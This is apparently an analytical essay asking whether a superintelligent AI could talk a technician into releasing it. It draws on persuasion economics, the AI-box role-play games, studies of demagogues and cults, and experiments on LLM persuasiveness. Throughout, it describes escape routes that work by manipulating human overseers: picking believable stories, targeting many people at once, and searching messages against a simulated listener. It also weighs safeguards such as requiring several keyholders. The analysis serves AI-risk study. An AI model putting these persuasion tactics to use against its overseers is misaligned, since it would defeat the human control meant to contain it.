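The AI's maximum success rate can be very low. Suppose the technician thinks there is a 2% chance that a fire is coming, is right about that, and would plug in the cable only if at least 80% sure. The AI can then succeed at most 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% of the time, and in most of those cases a fire really would be coming. When no fire is coming, the AI can persuade the technician at most about once in 200 attempts.

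But the AI may be able to choose its story. If the fire would kill people in the building, the technician might act on a probability of only 5%, and the ceiling rises to 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. The prosecutor must argue for one verdict against one defendant, whereas an AI can look for a claim the technician already half believes or would act on with little proof. Greater intelligence helps with that search, although each story still has its own ceiling.

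The model also assumes that both sides start with the same list of possibilities. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli considers using the model for persuasive AI and expects that defining that list would be practically impossible in most real cases. A clever speaker can bring up possibilities the listener had never thought of, and the averaging rule doesn't limit what the listener comes to believe about them.

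### When the prosecutor can only assert

The prosecutor reached 60% only because the judge could rely on the report. Suppose instead that there is no investigation and the prosecutor just talks. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker can say anything, true or false, without penalty.

Now the judge never convicts. If some speech would persuade the judge, the prosecutor would give it about every defendant, guilty or innocent. The judge would then learn nothing from hearing it, would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and would acquit. So no speech can persuade the judge, even if a superintelligence writes a far better one than any human lawyer could.

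Cheap talk can be useful when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a speaker can convey rough information, such as whether a number is high or low, but not its exact value. They also showed that communication becomes more informative, in a certain sense, as the two sides' interests become more similar. The prosecutor is an extreme case, since what the prosecutor wants doesn't depend on the truth at all.

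Most real persuaders are somewhere between the honest report and the empty speech. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a central bank that may be independent or may publish whatever the government wants, without the listener knowing which. Suppose, similarly, that there is a 50% chance that the prosecutor has faked the report to read "guilty". About 35 of the 70 innocent defendants then get a fake report. Even if every genuine report is accurate, the probability of guilt after a "guilty" report is only 30 ÷ 65, or 46%, so the judge acquits everyone. If the chance of faking is 40%, the probability is 30 ÷ 58, or 52%, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor can then make the genuine investigations slightly less accurate and get back to 60% convictions.

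So in this example a little distrust has no effect on the persuader's success, but once the chance of faking passes 3 in 7 (about 43%), convictions fall from 60% to zero. In the product formula, trust is a share that can grow or shrink smoothly, while here its effect is closer to all or nothing.

| What the judge knows or believes | Most convictions the prosecutor can get |
|---|---|
| The prosecutor can only assert | 0% |
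| The prosecutor fakes half the reports | 0% |
| The investigation always finds the truth | 30% |
| The prosecutor designs the investigation and reports honestly | 60% |
| Every report is accurate (the judge is mistaken) | 100% |

In the last row, the judge wrongly believes that every "guilty" report is accurate, and so convicts all 100 defendants if the prosecutor reports "guilty" every time. The lower figures apply only to listeners who ask why the speaker is telling them this and draw the right conclusion. Whether intelligence helps a persuader therefore depends a great deal on how far real people are from that standard.

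An AI that can only put text on a screen can still offer arguments that a listener can check. Sperber and colleagues discuss the philosopher Paul Grice's point that someone who presents a logical argument wants the audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, without having to trust the speaker. If the AI gives the technician a mathematical proof, a distrustful technician can go through it line by line. Intelligence helps here because finding a proof may be very hard even when checking it is easy.

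### Hard to find, easy to accept

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) argues that much ordinary persuasion works this way. In its model, a persuader has a set of true facts and wants the listener to believe some claim. The persuader can reveal any selection of the facts, and the problem is to decide whether some selection would raise the listener's belief to a given level.

Choosing which facts to report can be hard because one fact can change what another implies. A rising temperature reading suggests that the cooling system is failing. If the technician learns that someone replaced the sensor yesterday, the reading looks like a fault. If the technician then learns that the new sensor passed a test this morning, the reading is alarming again. The persuader therefore can't score each fact separately and report the best ones. With 10 facts there are 1,024 possible selections,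 and with 50 there are about a thousand trillion.

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning the time needed doesn't explode as the problem grows. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Large sudoku grids are a familiar example, since filling one in takes much longer than checking a completed one.

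The printed proof has a gap. Wojtowicz starts from exact cover, the hard problem of choosing from a collection of overlapping sets so that every element appears exactly once. He translates this into a persuasion problem, but the translation only guarantees that no element appears in *all* the chosen sets, a much weaker condition that makes the resulting problem easy. The theorem is still true, because one can start from a different hard problem, set cover. In this version, each fact rules out some rival explanations, but also one of the ways the persuader's claim could be true. One rival survives whatever the persuader reveals. With suitable probabilities, the listener is convinced only if the persuader eliminates all the other rivals using at most ten facts, which is equivalent to the set cover problem of finding at most ten sets that together contain every element.

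If it takes much more searching to find a persuasive message than to accept one, a speaker who is better at searching has an advantage. The listener can see that the facts presented support the conclusion, but would have to search for the facts that point the other way. This may be part of why people can be persuaded even when all the information is public. It also fits the evidence on current systems, since *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes the AI's advantage to producing more information faster.

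However, the theorem depends on some generous assumptions. The listener accepts every reported fact as true and never asks what the persuader left out, which makes them much more trusting than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. A more careful listener who saw ten coin tosses that all came up heads would ask whether the persuader had tossed the coin ten times or a thousand. The theorem also assumes that the persuader knows exactly how the listener would react to each combination of facts, which a real persuader would have to guess. And the "easy" check establishes only that the message works on the listener, not that its conclusion is true.

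NP-hardness limits a superintelligence too. If a persuader has to try every selection of facts, each additional fact doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more facts. But this is the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that some persuasion problems are easy. For example, picking the favourable results out of a set of independent measurements takes no great intelligence. A superintelligence would have the largest advantage where a persuasive message exists that it can find but humans can't. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are, and searching harder won't help if no selection of facts would persuade the technician.

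### Campaigns that fail and conversations that work

Field experiments on political campaigns give some idea of how much people resist persuasion in practice. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing experiments with nine new ones of their own. Their best estimate was that contact such as door-to-door visits, phone calls and post had zero effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election.

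Campaigns did have some effect when they contacted voters long before election day and measured the result immediately, but it faded. They also had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. Effects were more common in primaries and votes on single issues, where voters can't just go by party. This is roughly what we would expect if voters are vigilant, because in a general election they usually know which side they are on and what the campaign wants from them.

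The zero result is strong evidence that professional human campaigners have trouble persuading people in this setting, but weaker evidence about what is possible, because most of these campaigns used short, fairly standard messages. Kalla and Broockman's later work shows that a different approach can succeed where ordinary arguments don't.

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, some canvassers only gave arguments, and these conversations had no detectable effect. Others gave the same arguments but also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with the voter. Those conversations made attitudes more favourable for at least four months. The change was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which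 is 2 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 25 points.

This result partly supports both sides. Better arguments didn't make the difference, which counts against the idea that a superintelligence could win simply by out-arguing people. But people had to discover that listening and storytelling work, and a cleverer persuader might discover other methods or use these more skilfully. A chatbot can hold a patient conversation with someone who disagrees. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 participants in two experiments, using various conversational styles, and the participants' views became more moderate. However, these participants had agreed to take part, and the canvassers' method also needs a voter who is willing to stay and talk.

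### People argue less with a machine

Listeners also resist by arguing back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, run with Jung, on whether people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's view.

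People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind and see little point in trying it on an AI, which many participants thought had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

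Further experiments support this explanation. The AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they could not reply to. Tomaino concludes that people may accept opinions from an AI that they would reject from a person.

None of this advantage comes from intelligence, since the same kind of model wrote the replies under both labels. The advantage may also be limited to subjects people don't care much about. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. The label seems not to matter for conspiracy theories. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study in which the conversations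 worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. By contrast, PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to change their minds. But those participants were guessing, and agreeing with an opponent may have made them more likely to guess that it was an AI.

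The technician isn't discussing when to exercise and already knows the AI wants the cable plugged in. An employer who is still worried could tell the technician to try to change the AI's mind. In Tomaino's experiments, giving people that goal was enough to make them argue back.

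## Could a superintelligence persuade with words alone?

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could persuade a technician with words alone. The closest substitute is a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, devised the game in 2002. People kept telling him that an AI would be safe in sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers. He answered that an AI much smarter than a human would talk its way out, and they replied that they could just say no. So he offered to play the AI in a private chat and to pay $10 to any gatekeeper who held out.

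The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote a full set. The AI player may lie and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words that release it doesn't count. Gatekeepers can resist however they like, including by refusing to argue or stepping out of character, but they have to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

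In some ways these rules are harder on the gatekeeper than real life would be. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one that counts as working under the rules. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends, whereas the technician at the isolated computer could phone a colleague or go home and think about it overnight. On the other hand, the AI player is only human and has only a couple of hours to persuade the gatekeeper.

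Yudkowsky won the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, and the second, against David McFadzean that July, with the payment raised to $20. McFadzean knew that Russell had let the AI out and still couldn't imagine anything that would make him do the same. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky describes three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. With three wins in five games, his true success rate could be anything from about 15% to 95%, even if the games were a random sample, which they weren't.

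Others have repeated the game with mixed results. A player called Tuxedage won once as the AI, wondered whether it had been luck, then played the two challengers who offered the most money and lost to both. One of these games ran for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. The gatekeeper paid $300 for the game and would have owed $750 if the AI had got out. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes being certain of winning against a housemate, planning simply to refuse, and giving in after about four hours. No money was at stake. Datawitch expects that a second game would end the same way, but sooner.

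### What the game can show

If the reports are honest, they show that a firm resolve to refuse does not always hold over a text channel, since several people who had it gave in. They also show that people can be badly wrong about their own resistance, which matters to an organisation whose safety plan depends on an employee who feels sure of saying no.

The reports are little help in estimating how often this would happen. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players are volunteers who find the question interesting, and gatekeepers who win easily may not bother to write about it. Two commenters on Datawitch's account had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether such publication bias explains the AI's apparent success. Another commenter offered to play gatekeeper and bet $10,000 against $1,000 on keeping the AI in, but predicted that nobody would accept.

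Secrecy makes the wins hard to interpret. Yudkowsky says he withholds the transcripts because readers would say *they* wouldn't have fallen for that, when a different approach might have worked on them. But without a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether the AI player persuaded the gatekeeper to open the box or only to report having opened it, perhaps to draw attention to AI risk. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone, and his two expensive losses count against the idea that he staged his wins, since someone who could win only by arrangement would have had little reason to accept those games. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the logs and answer a few yes-or-no questions. That would help a lot, though Datawitch thinks the conversation would have gone differently if the players hadn't expected privacy.

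The largest problem is that nothing terrible happens when the gatekeeper gives in. Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 or $20 but only one of the three played for large sums. The gatekeeper who lost that one later said they had tried not to care about the money because they were curious about Yudkowsky's methods, and they doubted he could beat anyone with a real motive to win. A technician who fears a catastrophe has a much stronger motive than someone with a bet to win.

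A bet, however, gives gatekeepers a reason to refuse even after they believe that, in the story, releasing the AI is right. A real technician who became convinced that release would save lives would have no such reason, apart from keeping the job. A game without money may therefore be closer to reality in that respect if the gatekeeper really imagines the danger, but it is hard to know whether any of the gatekeepers did.

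*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that if Yudkowsky can talk his way out of a pretend box about half the time, he should have some chance of talking his way out of a real prison in a few hours, which seems very unlikely. A commenter on Datawitch's account similarly points out that prisoners and guards play something like this game every day, and the prisoners nearly always lose. Another replied that prisoners do escape, from hospital escorts and from prisons, but did not mention any who had talked a guard into letting them go. Prison guards have colleagues and supervisors, and they face a criminal penalty for opening the door. The comparison suggests that such safeguards work against human persuaders, and that the game removes most of them.

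### Prophets, demagogues and cult leaders

Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon persuaded audiences who had much more to lose. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that if they could take control of a country, a superintelligence could too, by choosing suitable humans and helping them to power. It was written after a debate with a friend who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, bargains disappear because buyers notice them. The friend argued that people similarly notice new ways of gaining influence and push back, whereas a computer can work normally one minute and be under a hacker's control the next.

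A stronger version of the argument combines the examples. Any one preacher or salesman fails with most people, but perhaps most people could be persuaded by someone. If so, an AI with the skills of every great persuader could use whichever approach suited each listener and persuade nearly everybody, without surpassing the best human at any single approach.

The reach of an AI that combined the skills of many great persuaders would depend on how much the groups they can win over overlap. Suppose there are 20 such persuaders, and each could win over 5% of the population. If no two of them appeal to the same person, the AI could win over everyone. If they all appeal to the same unusually suggestible 5%, the AI could win over only that 5%. If their appeal is statistically independent, the AI could win over 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. All three figures assume that the AI can tell which approach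 to use on each listener, or can try several without putting the listener off.

The skills may not transfer to an AI on a screen either. A reply to the essay points out that persuasion often depends on more than words. Charles Manson controlled his followers partly through drugs and power games, and the same sentence has a different effect when it comes from a large, frightening man, a small child or a machine. Another reply notes that AI can also produce images, voices and video. These expand what an AI could do, but they don't help one limited to text, and video would not let an AI supply drugs as Manson did.

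Another reply is that AI may not be able to become much more persuasive than the best humans. Persuading others has affected people's chances of reproducing for a very long time, so evolution should have made humans good at it, whereas it never selected for skill at advanced mathematics. It is therefore reasonable to expect machines to overtake people later in persuasion than in mathematics. But this argument can't show that humans are near the limit, and AI has already beaten expert persuaders in the text conversations studied in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

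### How much of it was persuasion?

The famous cases are also a selected sample. Imagine that a million people try to found a mass movement and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, decided entirely by luck. About ten will succeed, and historians will credit them with extraordinary gifts. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what skill can achieve.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that luck can't fully explain how dictators gained power, because they had an unusually explicit desire for it, and Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years in advance. But lottery winners also differ from the general population, because they all bought tickets, and luck still decides which ticket holders win. Dictators should instead be compared with equally ambitious people who never gained power, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambition fail.

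Its better answer is that an AI could accept bad odds, because it could support many people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It could also wait, as Lenin did for years until a war gave him his opportunity. This is plausible, but patience and a large number of helpers are resources, and an AI that had them would not be relying on words alone.

Selb and Munzert (2018) tested the demagogue example in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, using data on 455 public appearances that Hitler made between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi vote grew from under 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932, and the speeches may seem to be the reason.

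Selb and Munzert matched places Hitler visited with places he could equally well have visited but didn't, based on factors such as the number of voters, earlier Nazi results and the distance to an airfield. They then compared how the vote changed in each. The changes were similar, so the speeches seem to have added little locally. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from it. The largest was a 2.4-point fall in turnout in 1930, which may have been caused more by Nazi violence around the events than by anything Hitler said.

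The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. An emergency decree had cut the campaign to six days, the incumbent, Hindenburg, did not campaign in person, and Hitler flew around the country to make 21 appearances. The appearances won him some votes, though he lost the election. So the speeches worked best when he got intense attention for a short time and had little competition.

The study can't detect an effect that was equal everywhere, such as one that spread through national newspapers, though most of the press was hostile and Hitler had little access to it. It also doesn't measure his influence over the party members who did the organising. The study is still a serious problem for the argument from demagogues, because it suggests that the speeches of one of history's most notorious speakers changed few votes.

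Hitler's career also shows how much a persuader depends on having a way to reach people. In 1925 Bavaria banned him from speaking in public for two years, many other German states did the same, and attendance at Nazi meetings fell. Selb and Munzert cite research by Adena and colleagues, who found that places with better radio reception gave the Nazis less support before they took power, when broadcasts mostly favoured the government, and more support soon afterwards, when the party controlled the stations.

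Religions are weaker examples than they first appear. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* acknowledges that adult converts are hard to win, and that most religions have grown mainly through high birth rates, military conquest or adoption. It adds that a god who actually answered prayers would win converts far more easily, and that a persuader who failed with adults could turn to children. Both may be true, but influencing children over many years differs from persuading an adult in one evening.

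The Unification Church, or "Moonies", converted few of the people who signed up for its workshops, despite cults' reputation for being able to convert almost anyone and newspaper accusations that it brainwashed people. In 1979 the sociologist Eileen Barker tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of its residential workshops near London. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Galanter (1980) found nearly the same in the United States in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, where 71% dropped out after the first two days of a 21-day programme and 9% eventually joined.

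Critics of Barker's conclusion were alarmed by similar figures. Nearly 4% of the people who came to a workshop were still members two years later, many of them as full-time missionaries who had given up their previous lives. Only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and they then went home to their families and jobs. Both sides have a point, since a parent whose daughter attended a workshop could be fairly confident that she wouldn't join for long, while a recruiter with a thousand guests could expect almost forty lasting members.

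### One success in a hundred

Like the parent and the recruiter, people who argue about superpersuasion are asking about different probabilities. Yudkowsky's rules exclude an AI that escapes by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", because the game tests whether one particular, forewarned person can hold out. A real AI might escape by persuading the janitor instead.

If an AI has a probability p of persuading each person, and it tries n people independently, then

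P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of 100 people, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The AI therefore has about a 63% chance of persuading at least one of them, even though any one sceptic who says "it wouldn't work on me" is probably right.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers "AI psychosis", a loose term for people developing delusions in long conversations with chatbots, as evidence that some people are already highly susceptible to AI persuasion. The essay describes some of them as wrecking their lives for no gain. It concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect more ordinary people. These cases come from a huge number of users, and nobody chose in advance who would be affected or what they would do. They therefore support the claim that an AI could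 persuade someone, but are little evidence of whether it could persuade a particular person.

The essay relies on the harder claim when it suggests that an AI could win over the head of a leading AI company. There are only a few such people, and if there were five, each with a 1% chance of being persuaded, the AI would have about a 5% chance of persuading at least one. The essay argues that the odds are better than this because these leaders already tend to believe that AI will turn out well and are biased towards their own creations. That might make them easier to persuade than a suspicious technician, but it is a guess about a handful of individuals.

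An isolated AI that talks with one technician has only one target (n = 1), and it can't raise n to 100 by being cleverer in that conversation. It needs more channels, or many night shifts with different staff.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because people talk to each other. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, one in ten of those who refuse reports it, and the employer switches it off after the first report. Its chance of ever succeeding then levels off at about 9%, however many people it could approach.

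| People available | Chance of at least one success, if attempts are independent | Same, if one refusal in ten ends the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% |
| 300 | 95% | 9% |

An AI that could hold all 100 conversations at once would escape this limit, since the warnings would come too late. It would need 100 open channels and either many copies of itself or great speed.

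The attempts may not be independent even if nobody is warned. "A 1% chance per person" might mean that one person in a hundred is susceptible, which is what the calculation assumes. It could also mean that there is a 1% chance that the AI's method works on people at all, in which case it works on all 100 or on none, and the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. Forecasts of superpersuasion often mix these two kinds of uncertainty, but trying more people reduces only the first.

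An organisation can also reduce the AI's chance of success by requiring several people to agree. If the cable needs two keys and each keyholder has an independent 1% chance of giving in, the AI's chance falls to 1 in 10,000. With five keyholders, it is about 3% even if each has a 50% chance of giving in. Yudkowsky proposed versions of his game with a committee of gatekeepers but said he had no time to run them. They would be worth running because here too the attempts may not be independent. A keyholder the AI has persuaded could help persuade the others, and a colleague may be more convincing than a machine.

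### Weaknesses nobody has found yet

Some people think the main danger is that a superintelligence would study a listener the way a security specialist studies a computer, as a system of parts that might react strangely to the right input. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the AI as a very good version of a human persuader. On this view, the AI would look for any sequence of words that led to the outcome it wanted, whether or not they resembled an argument. Being determined to reject all arguments would then not protect the listener, just as a strong password does not protect a computer with a faulty chip.

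Nobody can point to such a sequence of words, so the case rests on past surprises in computer security. For example, researchers recovered a 378-bit secret encryption key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light of a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. Most people would say that a camera can't read a key even from the phone's own power light. The phone's power use varies slightly as it calculates with the key, which makes the speakers' light flicker. The flicker is much too fast to capture at 60 frames a second, but a phone camera records each frame line by line, so it measures the light far more often.

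A programmer can prove mathematically that a program never writes to a certain part of memory, but another attack, called Rowhammer, can still change the data there. Reading nearby memory cells in a rapid pattern can disturb the electrical charge in that part of memory and flip the stored bits. The proof is valid but relies on the false assumption that memory works as designed.

Sceptics answer that the claim about minds can't be tested. If no human can foresee the weakness, a thousand failed attempts to find it prove nothing, because believers can always say that a cleverer mind would have succeeded. Believers reply that "I can't imagine how" has often been poor evidence that something is impossible. Yudkowsky says in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that when people can't think of any argument that would convince them, they have only run a mental search that hasn't found one yet. Anyone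 asked to rule out Rowhammer before its discovery would have been in the same position.

The rejoinder is right about imagination, but it doesn't show that a weakness of the required kind exists. People who make this argument accept that some things are beyond any intelligence, such as travelling between galaxies much faster than light, so they need a reason to class control of a human mind with Rowhammer instead. They argue that human minds would fail any ordinary security standard, because people accept invalid arguments, harm themselves and pass bad ideas on to one another. People do have these weaknesses, but in software, an input that makes a program misbehave is much easier to find than one that makes it carry out the attacker's chosen command, and the AI needs the technician to do something specific.

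The security researchers also had advantages that a persuader lacks. They could buy the same phone and restart it after each failed attack, and an attack that worked on one phone would probably work on others of the same model. The persuader has only this one technician, who remembers the previous attempt. News of hacking, like news of great persuaders, is selective because it mostly covers successes.

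A reply to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could get around the problem of practice by simulating the person it wants to persuade. If the simulation were accurate enough, the AI could try any number of messages on it and use the one that worked best. In principle, this would turn persuasion into a search problem, the kind of problem where intelligence and computing power help most.

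The simulation would have to be extremely accurate, though. Suppose the AI tests a million messages, of which ten would persuade the technician, and the simulation correctly flags all ten. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it will flag about a thousand messages that don't work. A message chosen from those flagged then has only about a 1% chance of succeeding. For an even chance, the simulation must wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000. Testing more messages doesn't improve these odds unless the simulation also improves, because the number of wrongly flagged messages grows in proportion to the number that work. The AI could improve the simulation by watching how the technician reacts, but that takes time and requires a conversation, which the technician can end.

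None of this rules out a hidden weakness, and a superintelligence might need far less data than these numbers imply. Researchers can now test a milder form of the idea. If greater intelligence keeps uncovering better ways to persuade people, more capable models should already persuade willing listeners better than less capable ones.

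## Does a more capable AI persuade better when people are listening?

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. This keeps reach and attention close to 100%, so a better persuader can outperform others only by having a larger effect per contact. This is the one factor that sceptics agree intelligence improves. If cleverer systems keep finding much better ways to persuade people, we should see it in the results of these experiments.

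### Bigger models, one message at a time

An early test used single written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, such as affirmative action and healthcare for veterans. Of the 25,982 American adults they recruited, some read one of these messages, some read a message written by human researchers, and the rest read nothing. Everyone rated their agreement with a policy. Messages from a model of average size shifted readers' agreement by 5.8 percentage points.

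Larger models did better, roughly according to this formula:

effect in pp ≈ 5.8 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ 37.9 billion)

Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, every tenfold increase in size adds about 1.26 × 2.3 = 2.9 pp. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion therefore adds as much as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best commercial models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

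A logarithmic curve gets flatter but never stops rising, so it doesn't by itself imply a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted an "imminent ceiling" for single messages because the best models already had perfect scores on a test of whether their messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models with low scores persuaded nobody, and once the researchers took the scores into account, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The scores explain well why bad models failed to persuade, but they are a weaker basis for a forecast, because a test of basic competence doesn't distinguish a competent message from a brilliant one.

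None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers, and other early research also found no significant difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with people. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (SD), which is half a point on a 100-point scale if the SD is 25. That difference was not statistically significant, but the results varied much more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the models went back as far as GPT-3, and seven of the twelve comparisons used one-off messages. The average is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be in a conversation.

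### Size, training, prompts and personal data

The largest experiments on persuasion through conversation ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and *Science* published them in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them.

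Conversation persuaded people more than a single message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 percentage points, while a conversation with it moved them by about 9. For the newer GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. But Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes results in which neither conversations nor customised messages did better than one basic argument.

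The *Science* experiments measured a model's scale by the computing power used in its main training. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 pp to the model's persuasive effect. Frontier models, the most advanced at the time, averaged 10.6 pp, so on this trend a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would reach about 13.8 pp. Post-training, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour, could make a bigger difference. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 pp more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were presumably the same size.

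Persuasiveness could rise only a little with model size and still rise a lot with capability, because post-training can also make a model better at reasoning. A more recent test suggests that the choice of model still matters a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that, before the eight-week field experiment, 1,000 people each had a single conversation about universal basic income or an unrelated topic. Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning moved opinion by 0.82 SD, and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning moved it by 0.56 SD. If the SD is 25 points, those shifts are 20.5 and 14 points. The models differ in developer, training and reasoning, so the test can't show which difference was responsible.

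Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a small-scale version of testing messages on a simulated listener. The method added 2.3 percentage points to the open models' starting persuasive effect of 7.3, and it made a model with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. For commercial models it added only 0.6 points to a starting effect of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

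Knowing more about the listener helped little. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.4 pp on average and never by more than 1 pp. The comparison understates what a persuader can gain from understanding people, because the models without this information could still respond to whatever the participant said, and because an AI would learn much more than nine facts about the technician in three weeks of night shifts.

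The choice of strategy mattered more. Telling models only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 percentage points, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to listen without judging as the human canvassers had done, worked less well than the basic instruction. The strategies that led models to make the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion, though the strength of the overall correlation is very uncertain.

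When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, down from 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions could produce an effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such an AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

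The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models making so many claims may run out of reliable facts. If so, a more knowledgeable model could be just as persuasive with fewer mistakes.

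### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds a comparison between AI and people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AIs were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to concentrate on facts.

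Their human opponents included members of the public, the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. The strongest group was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were.

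| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

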